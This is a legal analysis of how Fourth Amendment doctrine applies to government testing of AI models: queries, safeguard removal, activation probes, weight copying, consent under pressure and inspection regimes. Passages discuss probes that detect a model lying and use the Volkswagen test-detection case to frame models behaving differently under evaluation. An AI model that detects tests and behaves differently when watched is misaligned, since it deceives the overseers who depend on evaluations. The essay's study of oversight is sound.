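An agency that opens an ordinary account and questions a public model is probably not conducting a search. The closest precedent is *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), in which a plainclothes detective browsed in an adult bookshop and bought two magazines. The Supreme Court held that looking at goods on display to every customer was not a search, and that buying them was not a seizure because the shop had willingly sold them. An AI developer similarly sells its model's answers to the public.

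The developer's best reply is that it invited customers, not investigators trying to extract its secrets. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police took a drug-sniffing dog onto a man's porch. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because visitors have an implied invitation to knock at the door but not to bring a trained dog to look for evidence. A developer might say that its terms of service similarly limit the invitation, such as by banning attempts to copy the model's abilities. But *Jardines* concerned a home, where protection is strongest. A shopkeeper could not turn a detective's visit into a search by putting up a sign that banned police. The developer would have a much better case if the agency used a security flaw to get from the chat window into the company's servers.

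Testing an unreleased model is different because the public cannot access it. If officials accessed it without permission, the developer could rely on *See* and on the privacy rule in *Katz*. The government might reply that a model's answers to invented questions reveal nothing about anyone's private life, but that argument is weak after *Chatrie*. It might also reply that the developer plans to sell the same product next month. That argument would be stronger if the developer had already given thousands of customers early access without asking them to keep the results confidential. Otherwise, testing an unreleased model without consent is probably a search.

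Agencies often want to test a version of a model with reduced safeguards, as developers have given CAISI for some of its tests. *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987) suggests that removing safeguards is a separate search. The government's best argument against this is that the ability was already in the model, and the examiner only removed an obstacle to observing it. In *Hicks*, an officer who was lawfully in an apartment saw an expensive stereo that he thought was stolen, and moved it slightly to read the serial number. The Supreme Court held that moving the stereo was a separate search, even though the stereo had been in plain view, because moving it exposed something hidden. Turning off a model's refusals also exposes something hidden. If a developer has agreed only to tests of the product it intends to release, an examiner should get further permission before removing the safeguards.

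None of this applies to models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. An agency can run such a model on its own computers, remove the safeguards and examine every activation. The developer has willingly made copies available to the public, as the seller did in *Macon*.

### Reading activations

Reading a closed model's activations is more intrusive than asking it questions. The developer could compare it to *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house to detect heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because the device was not in general public use and revealed details of the home that the agents could otherwise have learned only by going inside. Activations also contain information that someone watching the outputs may miss. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, similarly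 points out that forensic software can find information on a device that the owner does not know is there. A developer may not know what its model's activations represent either, but it has still kept them on its own servers.

*Kyllo* depended heavily on the special protection of the home, and in *Dow* the Court allowed the government to use a precise camera on a factory. The government could also argue that an examiner who is lawfully running the model is only taking another measurement of the same computation. A model has no Fourth Amendment rights, so nobody can object that the examiner is invading the model's own privacy. *Hicks* is probably the better precedent for the developer, because the officer there was also lawfully present and still needed a reason to look at what was hidden.

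An examiner might use a probe that reads millions of activations and reports only whether the model seems to be lying. The government could compare this to the field test for cocaine in *Jacobsen*, but the comparison fails for most AI evaluations. Owning a model that lies is legal, unlike possessing cocaine, and the developer has good commercial reasons to keep the lying secret. A test that could show only whether a model reproduced a known illegal image would be much closer to *Jacobsen*.

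A probe may still make the search smaller. Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in computer searches, argues at The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, that the scale of an automated scan should depend mainly on its filter settings, because these determine what a human will see. This matters for large datasets. In the credit union case, Google scanned the location histories of 592 million people but at first gave police data on only 19 of them, according to *Hey You, Get Out of My Cloud Data!*, an article in the California Law Review. Under Kerr's approach, a probe set to report one score per answer would be a much narrower search than a recording of every activation that staff could explore later.

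Goyal and colleagues found that activations helped far more with some audits than with others. After *Chatrie*, that difference could affect whether reading activations is reasonable, but it should not affect whether doing so is a search.

### Copying the weights

Copying the weights is the most serious intrusion for the developer because the government could then run the model whenever it liked. It is unclear whether the copying itself is a search. The government could argue that it learns nothing by copying a file of numbers that no human can read, and that any search begins only when someone runs or analyses the model. The developer would reply that officials who plug a drive into its server have intruded on its property to obtain information, as in *Jones*. If they copied the file over a network, the developer would need a court to extend *Jones* to electronic trespass or to find a breach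 of privacy.

Running the copy is easier to classify. In *State v. McDonnell* (2023), as the ACLU describes it, a man let police copy his laptop's hard drive but withdrew his consent before they examined the copy. Maryland's highest court held that he still had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the data, so examining it was a search. A developer that handed over its weights for one set of tests, then withdrew permission before an agency began another set, could try the same argument.

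The developer could also argue that the copying was a seizure. The government seizes property when it meaningfully interferes with someone's possession of it. Driving away someone's car clearly does this, but a developer whose weights have been copied still has a working model. *Redefining Possessory Interests* (Taticchi 2010) reports that many courts have found no seizure when information is copied, because the owner still has it.

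*Fourth Amendment Seizures of Computer Data* (Kerr, 2010) describes a disagreement among courts about whether copying information seizes it. In *Hicks*, the Supreme Court held that writing down a stereo's serial number was not a seizure. A trial court applied the same reasoning when FBI agents downloaded a file from a remote server, because the defendant could still use the original. But in *United States v. Jefferson* (2008), another trial court held that agents had seized documents by photographing them, because the owner no longer had sole possession of the information. The Supreme Court has also repeatedly called wiretapping a "search and seizure", which suggests that recording a conversation can seize it.

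Kerr once thought that copying data was not a seizure. He now thinks it can be, and compares a seizure to freezing a crime scene, because both keep evidence under the government's control for later use. Under his test, copying protected data is a seizure if a machine copies it before any human has observed it and the copying interrupts the data's normal course of possession or transmission. An officer who reads a serial number and writes it down has not seized it, because the note only helps his memory. A government copy of a model's weights would probably be a seizure, because nobody can read and remember billions of them. A bulk recording of activations for later study would probably be one too, but an examiner's note of a score on the screen would probably not.

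The Colorado Supreme Court went further in *People v. Seymour* (2023). Police investigating an arson had asked Google who had searched for the address. The court thought obtaining the search history was probably not a search under the Fourth Amendment, but held that copying it was a seizure because it interfered with the user's right to exclude others. Kerr objects in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can Copying Data Be a Fourth Amendment Seizure* that officials nearly always have to copy digital information to obtain it, so the rules on what counts as a search would hardly matter if copying unprotected data were a seizure. On his view, an agency that saves a public chatbot's answers should not be seizing them, because it did not need a search to get them.

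The right to exclude is more important for weights than for, say, holiday photographs, because a developer's business can depend on being the only one able to run its model. The ACLU quotes the Supreme Court's statement in a 1987 case, also called *Carpenter v. United States*, that confidential business information "has long been recognized as property". The government would cite *Dow* in reply, but *Dow* was about whether photography was a search. Trade secret law may be more relevant to whether something is a seizure, because that depends on possession.

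A developer in Washington, D.C. would face another obstacle. The federal appeals court there has required a seizure to resemble a property wrong that an owner could have sued over at common law, the older body of judge-made law. Owners could traditionally sue over the taking of physical things, and the government could argue that copying a file is too different from that. Some modern courts allow similar suits over electronic records, which would help the developer.

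### Keeping a copy

A trial court in the same city has applied these rules to copied files. In FindLaw's *Richman v. United States*, the FBI had copied a law professor's computer in 2017 with his permission. It later searched the copy under warrants, closed the investigation in 2021 and kept the data. In September 2025, agents searched the copy again, this time without a warrant, for a new case against former FBI director James Comey. The court held that keeping the copy was a continuing seizure, which was reasonable while the files were secure but became unreasonable once the government showed it could not be trusted to protect them from unlawful searches. The court ordered the government to return the files but allowed it to first place one sealed copy with another court.

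*Richman* is one trial court's decision about a criminal investigation and intensely personal data. Still, an agency that receives weights for a test should agree in advance how long it may keep them and what else it may do with them. If a contractor tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and the agency reused its copy two years later to investigate fraud, the developer would have a plausible claim even if it had consented to the original test.

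### Personal data and the rights of users

A developer and its users can have separate claims over the same system. The developer has the stronger claim to the model's weights, source code and activations produced by test questions, while users have more at stake in their conversations and uploaded files. Users may also have an interest in activations, because the values a model computes while processing someone's message can reveal a good deal about that message. An examiner who uses only invented test questions avoids exposing users' messages in this way.

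Users' claims depend partly on the third-party doctrine, under which people often lose protection for information they give to a business. *Hey You, Get Out of My Cloud Data!* proposes a property-based approach to data that companies hold. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that forcing firms such as Amazon or Microsoft to give the government access to customers' data may be an unconstitutional search, especially if the customers had encrypted it. The argument could also help AI developers, many of whom rent computers from those firms. If an agency sought a developer's weights from the cloud provider, the developer could still object.

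Personal data inside the model is harder to classify. Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, and an examiner may be able to get one to output a person's address or part of a private email. If the agency uses a public chatbot, the nearest precedent is again *Macon*, because any customer could ask the same question. If the agency uses an unreleased model without permission, the developer can object to the search of its systems, but the person whose data was extracted does not automatically have a claim.

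That person's best argument is that the email was private and that a company's use of it for training did not give the government permission to read it. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court treated emails and documents as things people reasonably consider their own even when stored on a company's server. The argument would be weak for an address copied from a public website. Justice Gorsuch's property approach would also be hard to rely on, because he stressed that the user could review, edit and delete the location data. Someone whose words a model has memorised can do none of those things, and the words are not in a separate file that anyone could return.

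A safer way to test whether a model leaks private data is to look for artificial records that the developer planted in the training data. If the model repeats one, the examiner has found a leak without reading anything about a real person.

### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

In a well-known case, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when the cars were being tested. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University tested two Volkswagens and a BMW for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit. They used portable equipment to measure the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads in and around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the other 5 to 20 times. Both had passed the standard test at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, a state regulator. The BMW mostly stayed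 within the limit on the road.

The researchers had not read any code, so they could show a large gap between laboratory and road emissions but could not explain it. A faulty part might have explained some of the results. After they published their findings in 2014, the California regulator and the EPA questioned Volkswagen, which blamed technical problems and recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. The California regulator then tested updated cars and found that the problem remained. It varied the laboratory test to find the cause.

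A manufacturer needs an EPA certificate to sell a new model of car in the United States, and regulators made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation of the test results. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to detect official tests. The software used signs such as steering wheel position and speed to decide when to turn the emission controls fully on. Volkswagen eventually pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States and paid billions of dollars in penalties.

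West Virginia University is a public institution, so a court might well have treated its researchers as government actors. That would not have helped Volkswagen, because the researchers did not search anything belonging to the company. They had rented or borrowed the cars, and they measured exhaust released on public roads. Regulators could test lawfully obtained cars in the same way. If officials had entered Volkswagen's offices to copy its source code, that would have been a search requiring consent or legal authority. Withholding a certificate was a use of state power, but not itself a search.

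An AI agency could copy the researchers' method by comparing a model's behaviour in official tests with its behaviour for ordinary customers. This would not require a search if the model were on public sale. But the car researchers had a legal limit for each gram of pollution, and there is no similar measure of how much help a model may give with a cyberattack. They also had the cars in their possession, whereas an agency would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model and might need the developer's operational logs to see how the model behaved in normal use. Even if the agency found a difference in behaviour, it could not withhold a certificate until the developer explained the difference, because US developers do not need a certificate to release a model.

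## Voluntary access and when pressure makes it compulsory

US agencies have no certificate they can withhold from an AI developer, so they have generally tested unreleased models with the developer's permission. If the developer validly consents, the search needs neither a warrant nor evidence of wrongdoing, even when the examiner is a state agent. But consent given under enough pressure is not valid, and in 2026 the US government put considerable pressure on AI companies.

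### When agreement counts as consent

The basic test for voluntary consent to a search comes from *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973). During a traffic stop, a police officer asked to search a car. A passenger whose brother owned it said "Sure, go ahead" and opened the boot, and the police found stolen cheques in the car. The Supreme Court held that the government must prove consent was voluntary, and that courts should consider all the circumstances, including any pressure from officials and how well the person could resist it. A person can validly consent without knowing they can refuse, though the government's case is stronger if they knew.

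An AI company with lawyers and weeks to negotiate can refuse much more easily than a motorist stopped at the roadside, so it would struggle to argue that an official's manner had intimidated it. Arguments based on what the official claimed or threatened would be stronger.

In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), four officers told a 66-year-old widow that they had a warrant to search her house. She let them in, and they found a rifle that prosecutors used against her grandson, relying on her consent rather than a warrant to justify the search. The Supreme Court held that submitting to a claim of lawful authority is not consent, because the officers had in effect told her she had no right to refuse. If a CAISSI official told a developer that the law required it to admit testers, when no statute did, the developer's agreement would be weak evidence of consent.

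Lower courts usually accept consent given after officers truthfully say they will apply for a warrant, but are more doubtful if the officers had no grounds for one. By analogy, an official may warn a developer about a power the agency has and could properly use, but may not bluff.

Courts also tend to be less concerned about pressure from inspectors than from police. In *United States v. Thriftimart* (1970), food inspectors asked warehouse managers for permission to inspect, and the managers agreed without being told they could refuse. The Ninth Circuit upheld the inspections, partly because an inspector's request is less intimidating than an armed officer's.

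### Who can agree, and to how much

*Thriftimart* also shows that a manager in charge of a site can consent for the company. In *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a search can be valid if police reasonably but mistakenly believe that the person who consents has authority over the premises. An agency could reasonably rely on consent from an AI company's general counsel, but it could not easily claim that it believed a junior engineer had authority to hand over model weights, especially if its written agreement with the company named someone else as the contact.

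A business that merely holds someone else's property often cannot consent for the owner. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), a hotel clerk let police into a guest's room, and the Supreme Court held that only the guest could waive the guest's rights. A cloud provider that let an agency copy a developer's weights might similarly lack the authority to consent for the developer.

The limits of consent depend on what a reasonable person would have understood from the exchange. In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), a driver who knew that an officer was looking for drugs let him search the car, and the Supreme Court held that his consent covered opening a folded paper bag on the floor. The Court added that consent to search a boot would probably not cover breaking open a locked briefcase inside. A written testing agreement can settle most such questions in advance by specifying which version of a model the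 agency may test, whether the testers may read logs, and which other agencies may see the results.

Developers can usually withdraw consent. In *Mason v. Pulliam* (1977), a taxpayer lent business records to a tax agent and later demanded them back. The Fifth Circuit held that he could withdraw his consent, but this did not make the agent's earlier work unlawful. If a developer ended an agency's access, the agency could probably keep its finished test results. It would have much less right to start new tests on a copy of the weights, as the Maryland court's decision in *McDonnell* also suggests.

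### How the US arrangements developed

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to access their major new models before and after release and to work with them on measuring and reducing risks. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. The White House later told CAISI to remove the May announcement while officials worked on an executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times.

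Officials were also considering a review system for the most capable models. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the administration had no authority to require this vetting but could build a voluntary scheme with its agencies' existing tools.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

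The government's access lasts up to 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This period comes before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners rather than to the public, so the public release could be more than a month away when government testing starts.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. This is weaker than a promise that no such requirement will exist, because it leaves powers under other laws untouched. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue the government simply for treating the voluntary process as compulsory.

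The order required a detailed framework within 60 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and the White House said on August 3 that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then presented it to companies at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the companies were essentially relying on memory, and that one source summarised the definition of covered models as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". It also reports that it was still unclear how to tell which models were covered or who in government would review them.

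This secrecy could put a developer at a disadvantage in court if it later disagreed with an agency about what it had consented to. A judge would ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the exchange, and the developer would have to rely on its employees' recollections while the government had the document. The government would still have to prove consent, but a developer would be wise to send the agency its own written understanding of the terms before testing starts.

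| Arrangement | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements of 2024 and May 2026 | The five developers; testing before and after release; joint research | Detailed terms, such as how long the government may keep data and who else may see it |
| June 2026 order | The full text | The tests of hacking ability, and the score at which a model is covered |
| August 2026 framework | That it is voluntary, and that it should cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property and trusted partners | The text |
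| CAISSI's assessments | Reports published before June 2026 | Later results |

CAISSI lost some of its independence in 2026. In April, the White House forced out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the order. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that this arrangement was informal, and that by November CAISSI had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

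A developer that agreed to testing by a civilian agency's technical staff may not have expected White House officials to direct those staff. Their involvement would not usually invalidate the developer's consent, since one part of the government can often share lawfully obtained information with another. The developer would have a stronger objection if its agreement limited who could see the results. Critics quoted by AP fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence.

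### The case that approval is compulsory in practice

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, is the best-known critic of the claim that the scheme is voluntary. In *What Should Be Done*, written for Hyperdimensional in late June 2026, he calls the scheme "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main evidence is the government's treatment of two companies that month.

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress'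 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news".

Ball adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard, and he doubted they had the expertise to write a good one soon. He thinks the risks are real and wants licensed private auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety plans. Ball had a personal interest in these questions, because he was about to join OpenAI and was affiliated with Fathom, which promotes such auditors.

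Ball wrongly predicted that the refusals would continue. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic at the end of June, and the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in early July. But both companies had to wait for the government's decision, which supports his main point. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached much the same conclusion as Ball, who had served in a Republican administration.

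The government can reply that the order disclaims licensing and that export controls come from a different body of law. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* found little sign in the order of a desire to regulate the industry. That is a fair reading, but Wilson Sonsini had pointed out that the disclaimer did not mention export controls and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them.

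Ball's argument is mostly about permission to release a model, whereas the Fourth Amendment question is whether developers freely gave the government access. A government could block a model's release without examining it. The closest public evidence linking the two is the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling Anthropic that the controls were ending. According to DW, he wrote that this followed Anthropic's agreement to detect and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government. If that cooperation included access to models or logs, Anthropic could argue that it had agreed in order to get its products back on sale. The public accounts do not show what access it gave.

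There is also good evidence that developers wanted government testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements almost two years before the export controls, and in the week of the June order, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Developers get free expert testing and can tell customers that the government has examined their models. A court would probably treat the earlier agreements as voluntary and look more carefully at access that a developer first granted after June 12.

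### Contracts, Britain and the accord

The government is also a large customer. Since February, the Defense Department has tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a company out of defence work, following a dispute over a contract for AI services on classified systems. The two sides have been fighting over the designation in court. Other developers could reasonably conclude that refusing the government can be expensive, even though the contract dispute was not about access for evaluators. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in its analysis of the June order that companies staying out of the voluntary framework might face informal pressure.

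In September, the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A US official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain US organisations. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In October, the White House reversed its position after a British minister lobbied it, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

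Mint describes the September message as a request, while Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing. A court would want to know the message's wording and what officials said would happen if a company refused. None of the published accounts mentions a threat, although the export controls were only three months old at the time.

Officials have also begun to speak of voluntary promises as duties. Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding". Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, said Americans wanted to know that "we're requiring frontier labs" to address harms, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. His task force is considering mandatory incident reporting. In early December, the companies that signed the accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have an oversight committee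 meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. These deadlines make the audits look a little more like the encouraged private tests in *Skinner*, though the companies still choose their auditors.

### Threats from officials without formal power

The leading cases on informal pressure are about speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a distributor lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but in its letters it thanked the distributor for cooperating and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers visited to ask what he had done about the lists, and he stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly ignore officials' thinly veiled threats.

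*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a regulator. The NRA said that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had told executives at Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this would violate the First Amendment if true. It considered the regulator's power over the insurers, how they understood her message, her tone, and whether she had mentioned adverse consequences. An appeals court later held that she was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

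Suppose officials told the developer in the invented case that its next export licence application would go more smoothly if it let the evaluator read thirty days of logs. The developer could cite *Vullo*, because the licence has no obvious connection to the logs. If CAISSI argued that it could not have coerced anyone because it has no power to compel access, the developer could cite *Bantam Books*. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, issued the June letter to Anthropic, so a developer could reasonably take a hint from CAISSI seriously.

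These precedents may not fully apply to searches. Officials generally have no lawful way to suppress a book or an advocacy group because they dislike its views, so a threat gets them something they could not lawfully obtain. But an agency that wants logs may be able to compel them with a warrant or a subpoena, and telling the developer so is ordinary bargaining. *Vullo* also protected a group whose business partners were pressured, whereas consent to a search depends on whether the person who agreed did so freely. A court could use *Vullo*'s factors without accepting that every improper hint invalidates consent.

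A developer would also have to show that the pressure made a difference. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs said that federal officials had pushed social media companies to remove their posts. They lost because most could not link particular removals to the government, since the companies had often been enforcing their own policies. *Murthy* was about who may sue, not about consent, but a developer that had planned the same testing before officials contacted it would face a similar problem.

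### Access as the price of a contract or a licence

Government contracts often include inspection rights, and courts generally uphold them. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), an engineer working for the Navy had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts, and agents found a cheque that helped convict him of fraud. The Supreme Court held that, to get the work, he had given up any claim to keep those records private. It later vacated the judgment for other reasons, but has continued to cite the opinion. A developer that sells a model to the Defense Department under a contract that allows security testing will have little ground to object to that testing.

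The government has less freedom to attach conditions on matters outside the deal. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS. The government could control how the groups spent the grant, but could not use it to dictate what they said outside the funded program. This is another speech case, but a developer could argue by analogy that a contract for one model should not give the government access to the logs of all its other models.

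Appeals courts have sometimes rejected consent given in return for a benefit. Florida once required applicants for cash welfare to take a drug test. The Eleventh Circuit held in *Lebron v. Secretary* (2014) that agreeing to a test in order to get welfare did not by itself make the search reasonable. The state still had to justify testing people it did not suspect of drug use, and it failed to do so. But in *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Supreme Court had let New York stop payments to a mother who refused a caseworker's home visit. The Court thought the visit was probably not a search, and that it would have been reasonable if it were. These cases involve individuals and intimate matters, so courts would probably be less sympathetic to a company asked to show its test results than to the welfare applicant in *Lebron*.

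Conditions on permission to sell a product raise a different problem, because a company that refuses them cannot look for another customer. Two cases on the government's duty to pay for private property it takes suggest how a court might approach this problem. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that the government could require a pesticide maker to provide safety data, including trade secrets, in return for permission to sell. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit for which farmers had to give up part of their crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous.

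An agency would say that a model able to break into computer networks is much more like a pesticide. But Congress created the pesticide licensing system and set out what companies had to disclose and what they would get in return. No comparable statute covers AI models, and the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. If the Commerce Department made access to logs a condition of lifting an export control, it would have to find authority for that condition in export law. It would have a better case for demanding tests of the hacking ability that prompted the control than for demanding a month of unrelated logs.

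## Inspections without a warrant and the closely regulated industry rule

If a developer refuses an examination, the agency needs a statutory power to inspect. Even with that power, an inspector usually needs a warrant, or must at least let the company take its objections to a neutral decision-maker first. The main exception is for closely regulated industries, which are regulated so heavily that courts allow some inspections without a warrant. To send inspectors into AI companies unannounced, a government would have to bring AI within that exception, which it probably could not do today.

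### From housing inspectors to hotel registers

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), San Francisco prosecuted a tenant who had repeatedly refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that he could insist on a warrant because without one, an occupant cannot tell whether the inspection is necessary, how far it may go, or whether the inspector has any authority. But the Court made this kind of warrant easy to get. The inspector can rely on reasonable general standards, such as the time since the last inspection or the condition of the area, without suspecting a violation in a particular building. The Court also accepted that inspectors may need to act without a warrant in an emergency. On the same day, the Court extended the warrant rule to business premises in *See v. City of Seattle*, which involved a warehouse.

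An AI agency could probably meet the *Camara* standard without evidence of wrongdoing. For example, it might show a judge that it inspects every developer above a certain size once a year, and that the developer named in the warrant application is due for inspection.

The Court soon began to make exceptions. Judge Hartz traces their development in the Tenth Circuit's decision in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024). In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal agents broke the lock on a caterer's liquor storeroom and took bottles they suspected the caterer had illegally refilled. The Supreme Court held that Congress could authorise inspections of liquor sellers without a warrant, because officials had inspected them since before the Fourth Amendment existed. The Court still ruled against the agents, because the statute let the government fine a seller for refusing entry but did not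 let agents force their way in.

Gun dealers had no such history, but in *United States v. Biswell* (1972) the Court upheld the inspection of a pawnbroker's gun storeroom. The Court reasoned that inspections had to be frequent and unannounced to deter illegal sales. The pawnbroker had also chosen to take a federal licence, and each year the government sent him a copy of the rules describing inspectors' powers.

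*Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) limited the exception for closely regulated industries. The manager of an electrical and plumbing business had refused to admit a federal workplace safety inspector without a warrant. The government argued that businesses engaged in interstate commerce were already closely regulated, since they had to obey laws on wages and hours. The Court rejected this argument because the exception would then have covered nearly every employer. It also doubted that inspectors needed to skip the warrant to preserve surprise, since a judge can issue one without telling the business. Finally, the Court objected that the statute left inspectors almost free to choose whom to search and when.

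Mine inspectors had less freedom under the law in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which required at least four inspections a year of each underground mine and two of each surface mine, against published standards. If an owner refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an order. The Supreme Court upheld these warrantless inspections, even for stone quarries, which had come under federal regulation only in 1966. It reasoned that if a long history of regulation were essential, the government could never inspect a dangerous new industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant.

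*New York v. Burger* (1987) supplied the test that courts still use. Police officers visited a yard that dismantled cars, asked for the owner's licence and his record of parts, and learned that he had neither. They copied identification numbers in the yard and found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen. The Court first decided that the trade was closely regulated. It then set three conditions for inspecting such a trade without a warrant:

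- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
- The law must be an adequate substitute for a warrant, which means that it tells owners to expect inspections, defines what inspectors may examine, and limits their discretion.

New York's law met all three requirements. Stolen parts pass through a yard quickly, so inspectors had to arrive unannounced. The law allowed them to come only during business hours, and only to examine vehicles, parts and the required records. The owner's prosecution for possessing stolen property did not make the inspection improper.

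In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court declined to extend the exception to hotels. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an operator who refused could go to jail. The Court held, five to four, that operators must have a chance for precompliance review, in which a neutral decisionmaker reviews the demand before they can be punished for refusing. Only an operator who objects needs a hearing, and police who fear tampering can guard the register until the hearing. The majority counted four industries that the Supreme Court had found closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Justice Scalia replied in dissent that lower courts had added many others, including nursing homes, barbershops and rabbit dealers.

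### Whether advanced AI is closely regulated

No court appears to have decided whether AI development is a closely regulated industry, but *Johnson v. Smith* is a good guide to how one might approach the question. Scott Johnson boards and trains hunting dogs at his home in Kansas. State inspectors could arrive without notice, and charged $200 if nobody let them in within half an hour. Judge Hartz considered four factors: the history of warrantless inspections in the industry, how extensive and intrusive its regulation is, whether other jurisdictions regulate it similarly, and whether it would endanger the public if unregulated.

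Kansas had detailed rules on matters ranging from drainage to exercise. But it had inspected boarding kennels this way for only 33 years, and just nine states seemed to allow surprise routine inspections of them. The Tenth Circuit sent the case back for more evidence. After a trial, a federal judge struck down the inspections in June 2025 and barred the state from continuing them, as the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Johnson v. Smith* (2025) records. Kansas said it was complying, according to AgWeb's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*.

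A government lawyer could adapt these factors to AI by arguing that frontier AI is too new for a court to expect a history of inspections. The lawyer might add that governments have begun to regulate it, that it could cause a catastrophe, and that anyone who builds a frontier model in 2026 knows officials want to inspect it.

Officials have no tradition of inspecting software companies without warrants. In *Burger*, the Court could treat car junkyards as a new branch of the junk trade, which New York had inspected for at least 140 years, but AI did not grow out of a trade with a comparable history. The government would have to rely on the discussion of nuclear power in *Dewey*. Hartz accepts that a new industry can qualify without a history of inspection if it presents a substantial new threat, so the lack of one would not defeat the government's argument.

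The extent of regulation is a bigger problem. Privacy, employment and consumer laws apply to AI companies, but also to most other companies, and the Court refused to count general laws of this kind in *Barlow's* and *Patel*. Export controls can cover particular models, but they restrict who may receive a model and don't set out when an inspector may visit. California's SB 53 is aimed at AI developers, but it mostly requires them to publish and report information. The June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. A developer reading these rules would not conclude that inspectors could arrive at any time.

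The FRONTIER Act would change this considerably. Large developers would have to meet federal standards for their safety frameworks, register and disclose their owners, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and usually send the government a quarterly summary of risks from internal use. As Hartz reads *Patel*, the government could not cite the access clause as further evidence of close regulation, because a law cannot make an industry closely regulated just by ordering inspections. Otherwise, any inspection law could be used to justify its own inspections.

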